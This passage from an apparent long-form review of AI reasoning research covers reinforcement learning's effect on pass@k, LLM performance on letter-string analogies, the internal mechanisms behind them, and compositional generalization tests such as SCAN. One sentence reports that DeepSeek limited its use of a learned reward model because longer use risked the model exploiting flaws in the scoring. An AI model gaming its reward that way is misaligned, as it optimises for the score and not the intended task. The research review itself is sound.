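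| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all of them among the 23. By contrast, a model distilled from R1, or trained on R1's answers, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The network was evidently capable of solving more problems, and it could learn from a stronger model's answers what it had not learned by trial and error.

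Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Their evidence for a large gain in reliability is strong, but their evidence for a fixed limit is weaker. Between training steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 on new problems, so the narrowing may come partly from training on the same 2,000 problems for too long. Of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms they tried, one scored about half a point higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets.

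Models can also reach correct AIME answers by luck, because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The team read the working for the hardest problems the base model had solved, and found valid reasoning in at least one answer for five of the six problems they could judge. But in one of the two base-model answers they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right result because the two errors cancel. Luck can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the results were much the same on the programming tests, which are very hard to pass by chance.

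A deeper objection is that reliability and ability are hard to separate in long problems. Suppose a solution takes 30 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds on about 4% of attempts, although it has learned no new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning on solvable subtasks builds complex solutions that the base model lacked, and it cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training. On this view, a model can get better at hierarchical problems, where goals split into subgoals, without learning any new steps.

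### Longer runs and later tests

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems from five fields. Training kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself. When progress stalled, the team replaced that copy with a more recent one, and scores began rising again. The final model gained 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. It gained far more on logic puzzles, partly because the starting model had put its answers in the wrong format.

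The run shows that scores can rise again after an early plateau. But these scores are averages, which can rise even if the model solves no problem that the starting model could never solve, and the starting model had already learned from R1's answers. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports another long run, in which accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps of doubling the length limit, then leveled off.

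In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues published *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, in which they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%, but at 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

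The "few decisions" in the paper's title make up 4% of an average answer, or about 250 tokens. Some are very simple. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The others are harder to imitate. The trained model often uses "Wait", but rules that inserted the word at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy by more than half. A method that makes the base model's likely answers even more likely, without training, brought no consistent gain on these problems. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed which token the model was most likely to produce at particular points, as well as increasing its confidence.

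The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, about six percentage points more than the trained model alone (95% interval: 0.8 to 11.0). So a model can gain most of the accuracy without losing the variety that makes repeated attempts useful. The mixture's lead over the base model was about as large, but the interval for that difference included zero. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

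Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the lost coverage to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training commits the model to one approach too early. Its remedy protects those solutions but adds no new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, based on a drop from 0.667 to 0.633 at 64 attempts. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the whole drop may be one problem.

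The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that new behavior is most likely near the edge of the base model's competence. The advantage formula gives a reason to expect this, since a model has nothing to learn from problems so hard that every answer is wrong, and little to gain from problems it already solves easily. For small models and ordinary amounts of training, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues' view that most of the gain is in reliability. None of these experiments tests the much larger runs at the leading companies.

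### What the extra stage was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates how much extra pretraining compute would match the gain from the reasoning stage. Anson Ho, who led the study of more than 200 language models, and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models. They used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably built on it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, while the reasoning stage probably added less than 20% to training compute.

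The figure doesn't count the extra computation needed to write longer answers. Comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half the gain to training and half to longer answers, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. They don't know for certain which models share a base, and test problems may have leaked into the training data. They also suggest that the gain may exceed the transformer's. This is plausible if the earlier 7-fold estimate for the transformer is right, but not if the 352-fold estimate is.

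The gains were widespread, but about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Ho and Berg expect the method to help most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks consist of such questions, so it is hard to tell how much the method helps elsewhere.

In the terms used here, reasoning models are a new design because they add a training stage. The group comparison refines an old rule, and companies scaled the new stage once it existed. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), OpenAI reported using ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, which probably accounts for most of the improvement between them. The post calls the change "a small paradigm shift". It says the step to o3 probably also required more practice tasks, but leaves open whether these came mostly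 from paid human work or from AI systems and other programs. The post would count tasks produced simply by running AI systems for longer as more compute, but would not count large-scale human work on tasks as better algorithms.

### Why the rule had to wait

Williams's rule can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success 93% of the time. If it gets the question right only once in a thousand attempts, that falls to 1.6%. A network with no pretraining that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts. Programs can learn Atari games or Go from scratch because they have far fewer moves to choose from.

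A capable base model therefore had to come first. Training DeepSeek's took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs by the usual counting rule, some 50 trillion times as much as training the digit reader of 1989. Ingenuity could not have replaced that compute in 1992. Somebody also had to collect hard problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek had to bet that skipping human-written solutions would help the model explore.

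The need for a checker still limits the method. For general requests, where no program can check whether an answer is good, DeepSeek scored answers with a neural network trained on preferences. It used that reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's training because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the network's scoring.

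## Letter-string analogies: performance and internal mechanism

Mathematics and programming problems require many skills, so rising scores on them are weak evidence about analogy in particular. Letter-string problems come closer to testing analogy alone. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they see the last letter move one place along the alphabet and make the same change to ijk. But ijd is also defensible, since it follows the more literal rule "replace the last letter with d".

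The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simple setting for studying analogy, and he and Melanie Mitchell built a computer model, Copycat, to solve them. A solver needs almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. In Gentner's terms, the letters are the objects and "comes next" is the relation to carry over.

### GPT-3 against students

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string problems to 57 undergraduates at UCLA and to GPT-3. The problems used six kinds of change:

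- extend the sequence (abcd becomes abcde)
- move the last letter forward (abcd becomes abce)
- move the first letter back (bcde becomes acde)
- remove a repeated letter (abbcd becomes abcd)
- repair a faulty sequence (abcwe becomes abcde)
- sort the letters (adcbe becomes abcde)

Some problems also required broader generalization, for example from letters to numbers, or from abc and abd to the words cold, cool and warm. GPT-3 beat the average student on most kinds of problem, without training aimed at such puzzles.

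In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell point out that the puzzles have no single correct answer, so Webb's team had to decide by intuition which answers to count as correct. Lewis and Mitchell kept the same scoring but recruited new participants, 136 adults from the paid-survey site Prolific. On the simplest problems, these adults scored higher than the students had and generally beat GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So GPT-3's win over the students depended partly on which people took the test.

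### Reordered alphabets

Contamination is a more serious worry, because GPT-3's training data contained the alphabet in its usual order many times, and perhaps similar puzzles too. Researchers can check for this with a counterfactual task, a familiar problem changed so that memorized material no longer helps. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tried this in 2023 with shuffled alphabets and with larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did poorly on both.

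Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets at each level, and wrote 420 problems per level. They added 420 problems with the ordinary alphabet and 40 with alphabets made of other symbols. Every prompt began by listing the alphabet in use. Averaged over everything, the results were:

| Solver | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
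| People | 75.3% | 73.4–77.3% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 46.7–50.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 33.0–37.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 43.1–47.3% |

People did about as well on heavily reordered alphabets as on the ordinary one. The models got worse as the reordering increased, and much worse on the symbols. GPT-4, the newest of the three, was no better than GPT-3.

The scoring doesn't explain the gap between people and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell read samples of wrong answers and found that about 39% of the human ones fitted another valid rule, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. Counting all such answers as correct would raise accuracy to roughly 85% for people and 57% for GPT-4, leaving the gap almost as wide as before.

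### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that reordered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. A solver has to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting.

It is easier to judge this reply after solving an item by hand. Lewis and Mitchell's sample prompt uses an alphabet in which b and u have changed places:

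a u c d e … q r s t b v w x y z

Suppose a u c d becomes a u c e. What does q r s t become?

1. Only the last letter of the first string changed, from d to e.
2. In this alphabet e comes right after d, so the rule is "replace the last letter with the next one".
3. The letter right after t is b, so the answer is q r s b.

A solver will answer q r s u if it reverts to the ordinary alphabet, or q r s e if it follows the literal rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample problem, the string to change is i j k l and the answer is i j k m in either alphabet, so a model could get it right while ignoring the new order. Scores on lightly reordered alphabets may therefore overstate how well models use the new order.

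Webb and his co-authors tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it wrote code that converted the letters to positions. The example above would become "1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 5, so what does 17 18 19 20 become?", and the answer, 17 18 19 21, converts back to q r s b.

GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the letter-string problems, some of which used steps of two letters. When it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people (P = 0.92). The human groups had 99 participants for one-letter steps and 97 for two-letter steps. The same system solved only 22.5% when told not to run code, so running code accounted for the improvement. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning first helped a little, but it still did much worse than people.

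This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the right rule once the positions were available, but weaker evidence that counting was the only obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell had asked GPT-4 for the letter before or after a given one in their reordered alphabets, and it was right 93–100% of the time. So GPT-4 could usually do step 3 in the example, at least for shifts of one letter. It did much worse on a task closer to step 2. When Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were in the new alphabet, with true distances between −2 and 2, it was right 10.8% of the time.

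Whether that failure counts as a failure of analogy depends on where analogy starts. If it starts with relations that are already described, as in Gentner's theory, the code only supplied the description. If analogy includes finding the relations, the code did part of the analogy. Webb and his co-authors answer that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so on its own. That seems a fair defense of the whole system. The ability to run code counts as a new design, since it adds a program around the model.

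### Children, adults and unfamiliar symbols

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, April 2026) tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models on short puzzles such as "if ab changes to ac, what does gh change to?" All of them attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then equivalent ones in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of keyboard symbols. Each model took the test about as many times as there were adults, with slightly different letters each time.

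| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children's scores hardly changed from one alphabet to the next. GPT-4o scored much higher than the children on Latin letters but lower on symbols. The models applied the literal rule in 5% to 21% of their answers, which the children and adults never did.

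Stevenson's team tested the counting explanation by asking the models which symbol comes one or two places before or after another. Llama did well on this with Latin and Greek letters but badly with symbols, so its trouble with the symbol analogies may well come from losing its place in the list. Claude 3.5 did about equally well with all three lists, yet its analogies still got worse, so counting can't be the whole explanation for that model.

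The symbol scores in the table are less reliable than they look. When the team put the same symbols in the order of their standard computer codes, Claude's score rose from 40% to 72% on a smaller set of items, matching its score on Greek and slightly exceeding the children's score on the original symbols. Gemma's rose from 4% to 36%, while GPT-4o's didn't improve. The published symbol list also doesn't fit the listed answers to three of the five symbol puzzles. This is probably a misprint, because adults could hardly have scored 89% with the wrong list.

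The limit on answer length matters more. Each model could write at most ten tokens, which is enough for an answer but not for any working. This makes the comparison with a child answering on a tablet fair, but it rules out the long written reasoning that has brought large gains in mathematics.

All four models date from 2024, and none of these studies includes a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models can run code or number the letters as they reason, so they would probably do far better, but that is a guess. Among the models Stevenson's team tested, larger ones generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, most clearly on symbols. Scaling was narrowing the gap, though it was still wide at 405 billion parameters.

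### How a transformer can work with roles

Scores alone can't reveal whether a model found the abstract pattern or relied on something shallower. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside one instead. (Webb is a co-author of this paper, as Mitchell is of the study with children, so a few people produced much of the evidence on both sides.)

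They studied Llama3-70B, an ordinary transformer, on a simpler puzzle. Each example has three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model sees two complete examples before it has to finish a third. With everyday words, a problem would look like this:

dog lamp dog, cup tree cup, pen rock …

The answer is "pen". The actual problems used tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between words could not help. Llama3-70B still got 95% right.

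To follow the mechanism, one needs to know a little more about attention. A transformer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them lists of numbers. The head's output at token i is a weighted sum of the values of the tokens up to that point:

output(i) = Σ w(i, j) × v(j), with w(i, j) proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, the sum runs over the tokens j, and d is the dimension of the query. The queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and the values determine what information it copies from them. A head can therefore attend to a matching word and copy something other than the word itself.

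Yang's team found that Llama3-70B solves the puzzle in three stages:

1. Abstraction. In early layers, some heads connect the second "dog" to the first because the words match. They bring back the first word's position in its example and leave the word itself behind. The third token now carries the information "same as the first", which works like the variable A. In an ABB example it would carry "same as the second", or B.
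2. Induction over the pattern. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at the last token of each complete example and collect the variables there. Both are A, so A should come next.
3. Retrieval. In later layers, other heads look for whatever plays the role of A in the unfinished example and bring back the actual word, pen.

The most persuasive evidence comes from copying activity between two prompts:

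| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| dog lamp dog, cup tree cup, pen rock … | ABA | pen |
| lamp dog dog, tree cup cup, rock pen … | ABB | pen |

The complete examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the right answer is the same. Suppose the researchers take a head's output from the second prompt and insert it into the first. If the output represents a word, the answer should stay the same. If it represents the role B, the model should now answer rock, the second word of its unfinished example. They measured the effect with the score

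s = [f*(rock) − f*(pen)] − [f(rock) − f(pen)]

where f is the model's raw preference for a word before the swap and f* is its preference afterwards. A positive score means that the swap pushed the model toward rock.

The effect appeared in early layers at the last word of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the three-stage account predicts. In a similar test that swapped the words but kept the pattern, the retrieval stage appeared in later layers. The heads also attended where the account predicts, and the outputs of the first two groups of heads were similar when the roles matched, whatever the words were. Yang and colleagues conclude from these tests, and from others in which they disabled heads, that the mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for the task.

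The team took the idea for the first stage of this mechanism from the Abstractor, a modified transformer whose designers deliberately separated relations from the objects they connect. Llama3-70B developed the same separation through ordinary training, although its engineers did not build the mechanism in.

### Varied data produced the mechanism

Since a 70-billion-parameter model comes with fixed training data, it can't reveal what made the mechanism appear. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained networks of their own on ABA and ABB sequences, using the settings of the smallest GPT-2. (Size isn't essential: according to *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and apply it.)

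They tested for the mechanism by changing a network's activity z at the third token of the complete example. They subtracted the average activity for ABA examples and added the average for ABB examples:

z → z − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

If the network represents the role separately from the word, this should switch its answer to the other rule's. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the answer switches.

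| What varied | Least varied data | Most varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems, even though their flip rate was only 5%. They used a shortcut based on the statistics of individual tokens. When Li and Webb trained such networks on tokens that always played the same role, then reversed the roles in the test, the networks failed, while those with larger vocabularies passed. Networks can therefore score well on familiar kinds of problem with or without the shortcut, so the critics were right to ask for counterfactual tests.

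More training could also replace the shortcut. When Li and Webb kept training networks with small vocabularies long after the networks' scores had stopped improving, the mechanism eventually developed. In this small case, more compute with the same method and the same kind of data was enough.

The architecture made little difference. Li and Webb removed three transformer features that looked useful for handling symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention showed the same signs of the mechanism. They conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause.

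This is compatible with the evidence that transformers need much less compute than LSTMs to predict text, because a network may be able to learn something but need far more compute to do it. The puzzle is also tiny, and the networks were trained on nothing else. After the first stage, their mechanism differed from Llama's. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the internal representation of the words until the right word was in position to become the output.

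### Sameness and order

These experiments all involve one relation, sameness. Attention is well suited to detecting it because attention compares queries and keys for similarity. Letter-string analogies usually also depend on order. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same operation could represent other relations, but their puzzle doesn't test this.

The results on letter strings suggest that sameness transfers more easily than relations of order. When Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule separately, the models had no trouble repeating a symbol in any alphabet. With the symbol list, they all struggled to go back one place or forward two. They could sometimes go forward one place, which a model can do by finding the symbol in the list and copying what follows it. Stevenson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the concept "antonym" had a stable representation inside language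 models but "previous" and "next" did not.

A plausible reading is that ordinary training gave these models a general way to handle "same" and "different", while their grasp of order depended much more on memorized sequences. But the evidence comes from different models and tasks, and none of these studies traced a letter-string problem with a reordered alphabet through a model's layers.

### Finding a relation and failing to apply it

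In analogies between words, a model can fail later, after it has identified the relation. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to …" in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only problems where the model knew the facts when asked directly. They also discarded problems it could solve without seeing the first pair, since these don't require an analogy.

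They then decoded what the models represented at each word. Facts about the individual names were present whether the model answered correctly or not. The relation, here "author of", was much harder to find when the model answered incorrectly.

To distinguish failures to find the relation from failures to apply it, Lee's team tried to correct the model's wrong answers. They first replaced the opening pair with one that had the same relation, taken from a problem the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the model's internal representation of the second name (Jane Austen) onto the word "as", which connects the two halves of the analogy.

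| Model | Fixed by a better first pair | Fixed by copying, of the rest | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

In the middle-column failures, the network already had the information it needed, and moving that information elsewhere in the network was enough to produce the right answer. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it. The numbers in that column are somewhat inflated because the team reported whichever combination of layers worked best. The repairs also covered only three relations (authors, composers and official languages).

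The same team also tested whether models could match a story to one with the same structure when a rival story shared more of the first story's nouns. When models succeeded, their representations of corresponding words in the two matching stories aligned, for example "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When they failed, the representations generally aligned better with the rival story.

### Stories and words in newer models

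*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) includes more recent models, but doesn't test them on letter strings. It uses probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular kind of information from a network's internal activity. The study compares what probes could extract from Llama 3 models with what the models answered when asked.

In one task, a model had to rank stories by how closely their structure matched that of a given story. Two stories counted as a match if they illustrated the same proverb, even if their characters and settings differed. In the other task, the model had to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every non-match.

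| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 1B, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as knowledge that the small model has but can't use, but their own control makes this doubtful. Parallel phrases in a sermon tend to be close together, and a method using only distance scored 0.98, better than the probe. The questions put to the models listed the phrases in random order, which removed that clue. The probe may therefore have mostly detected which phrases were near each other, not which were parallel.

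The story results are more informative. The Llama models picked the better match of two stories 45% to 49% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 89% of the time. This is a large improvement at recognizing analogies with little surface resemblance, but the newer models differ from the small ones in size, data and training stages, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused it. Within the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters made no difference.

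In analogies between single words, how language models compare with people depends heavily on which answers one compares. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave 846 problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They took human answers from an earlier study. New participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how well each answer preserved the relation.

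The raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's, but by at most 0.18 of a point. When Liu's team compared only the most common answer from each side, no model was significantly better than people, and two were slightly worse. The difference came from the weaker answers that some people gave. The models' settings had also excluded many of their unlikely answers.

The parallelogram theory represents words as points in space. In the analogy "A is to B as C is to D", it places D near B − A + C, so "woman" should lie near "queen − king + man". Good answers tended to fit this pattern in a standard map of word meanings. The language models' internal representations predicted the ratings much less well, so the models probably don't find their answers by this arithmetic.

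The ABA puzzle is the clearest case in this group for the dispute over scale and new ideas. Some psychologists had long argued that this kind of abstraction needs symbol-processing machinery from the start, but gradient descent on text produced something much like that machinery in an ordinary transformer. Models are weak at relations that depend on an unfamiliar order, and at carrying a relation they have found over to a new case. Larger models and the ability to run code both helped with unfamiliar alphabets, and neither is a new principle of learning. But none of these studies tested whether a current model, without running code, can match an eight-year-old on symbols in an order it has never seen.

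## Learning rules that nest: commands, meta-learning and a theory of depth

Letter-string puzzles have almost no nesting, because the solver finds one rule and applies it once. In ordinary language, people apply rules to the results of other rules. A child who has just learned "skip" can follow "skip around the cone twice", where "twice" applies to "skip around the cone" as a whole. Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts compositional generalization. Hierarchy here means parts inside larger parts, not goals and subgoals.

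### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks do not explain this ability. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A theory of the mind should explain why the two abilities always come together. They called this property systematicity.

It is easy to explain why a system that works with symbols can represent "Mary saw John" if it can represent "John saw Mary". It stores "John saw Mary" as saw(John, Mary), with separate symbols for the relation and the two people, so it already has everything it needs for saw(Mary, John). A neural network might instead represent each sentence as a single pattern of activity, and nothing about networks in general forces it to reuse the parts.

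The argument is about explanation as well as behavior. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of four sentences. A lookup table could list all four and never make a mistake, but it would not explain why every speaker has exactly those four.

Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Aizawa's reply that one can program a symbol machine that lacks it. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant this but note that blocking some of the combinations takes an extra rule. For the dispute about scaling, it is more useful to ask whether networks behave systematically, which researchers can test.

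### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

The commands use 13 words, and there are 20,910 of them. Lake and Baroni trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks in 180 configurations, five times each, and held back different commands for testing:

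| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks learned "jump" only by itself, but learned the other verbs both alone and in every combination, such as "walk twice". They then almost always failed to carry out commands such as "jump twice".

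The networks succeeded with "turn left" because they had seen its action, LTURN, among other actions many times, in commands such as "walk left", whereas they had only seen JUMP alone. "Jump" is also isolated in the network's internal representations. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, "run" scored 0.73 with "look", while the command most similar to "jump" scored only 0.15.

The networks could carry out new "jump" combinations if they had seen enough others in training. With 8 different combinations in the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Even when accuracy was high, some errors were strange. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

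Lake and Baroni themselves raise the objection that nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also disputes that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization. But people would have no trouble with "jump twice", presumably because they assume that a new verb works like the verbs they know, an assumption the networks lacked.

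One remedy researchers tried was a network that handled syntax and meaning separately. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) found that it did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. More data also helped, but *-CFQ* (2020), which studied a harder task with database questions, found that new combinations remained difficult at every training size.

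*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a study in which making language models larger did not improve their performance, or even reduced it, when they were fine-tuned on the task. Larger size did help when the models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better.

### Practice on changing grammars

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) keeps a standard transformer but changes the tasks it is trained on. The paper calls its method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

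Each problem, or episode, uses an invented language whose words stand for colored circles or ways of rearranging them. In the language used to test people, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" repeats the color before it three times, "blicket" puts the color after it between two copies of the color before it, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on its two sides. What does "wif blicket dax kiki lug" mean?

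1. "Kiki" applies to everything on either side of it, so the command splits into "wif blicket dax" and "lug".
2. "Wif blicket dax" is green red green.
3. "Lug" is blue.
4. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, giving blue green red green.

The rules and the meanings of the words change from one episode to the next, so the network can't rely on meanings stored in its weights, as it could in ordinary training, where "dax" would always mean red. It receives up to 14 worked examples and a new command as one input. To reduce its error, it has to infer the meanings from the examples and combine them. The transformer had only about 1.4 million parameters and trained on 100,000 episodes. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, which used a grammar the network had not seen.

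For comparison, Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 studied 14 examples and answered 10 new commands.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one color | 24.4% | 56.3% |

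The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed human-like errors into the network's training answers, at about the rate people made them. It is more informative that the network from the best training run got every command right when it gave its most likely answer. People needed no such training beforehand, at least within the experiment.

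The method also solved the "jump" test. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the commands wrong, so the new architecture alone had not helped. Training with word meanings that changed between episodes cut the error to 0.22%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success on another task, where a meta-trained network handled combinations of colors and animals that were missing from its examples.

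However, the network still got every command wrong in SCAN's test of longer action sequences. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical form. These failures are more relevant to nesting than the successes are. To handle a new verb in a familiar structure, the network need only treat it like other verbs, but a longer or more complex sentence requires applying its rules more times or in a new arrangement.

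### Small changes to the test

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network from the 2023 study, which its creators had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the language and the worked examples but replaced the final command with 100 random ones, testing each with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 commands, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

One of the failures was a command of the form "A surround B after B thrice", where "surround", "after" and "thrice" stand for the meanings of "blicket", "kiki" and "fep". The network could handle "B surround B after B thrice", but with A as the first word it gave the intended answer in only 46% of cases, or 64% when the worked examples were shuffled. Accuracy also depended on which color B was, although the rules should work the same way for every color. With the examples in their original order,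 accuracy was 62% when B was green and 16% when B was yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule "repeat three times" to other numbers. In training, the rules had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. When they trained a new network without rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training included lengths three and five.

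Lake and Baroni had already conceded part of this, writing that the method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes and that it would not handle forms of generalization the network had not practiced. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt and Wüst, 2025) likewise concludes that such methods succeed only in a narrow setting. The errors on ordinary commands in the original language are more damaging, because those commands were well within what the network had practiced.

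Nobody tested people on the new commands, so the human error rate is unknown. But someone who can repeat a color three or five times could very likely learn to repeat it four times.

### Is a new training diet a new idea?

The 2023 method used an existing architecture and an existing learning principle. The general approach was also old, since in 2017 Lake and Baroni had suggested "learning-to-learn" as a remedy for the SCAN failures, citing work from 1997.

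Goodale and Mascarenhas think the method is really a kind of pretraining. The network trains once, on long inputs that each contain a whole small task, and its weights never change afterwards, whereas a more typical form of meta-learning adjusts the weights again for every new task. This makes the method much like the way large language models learn from examples in a prompt, which also leaves their weights unchanged.

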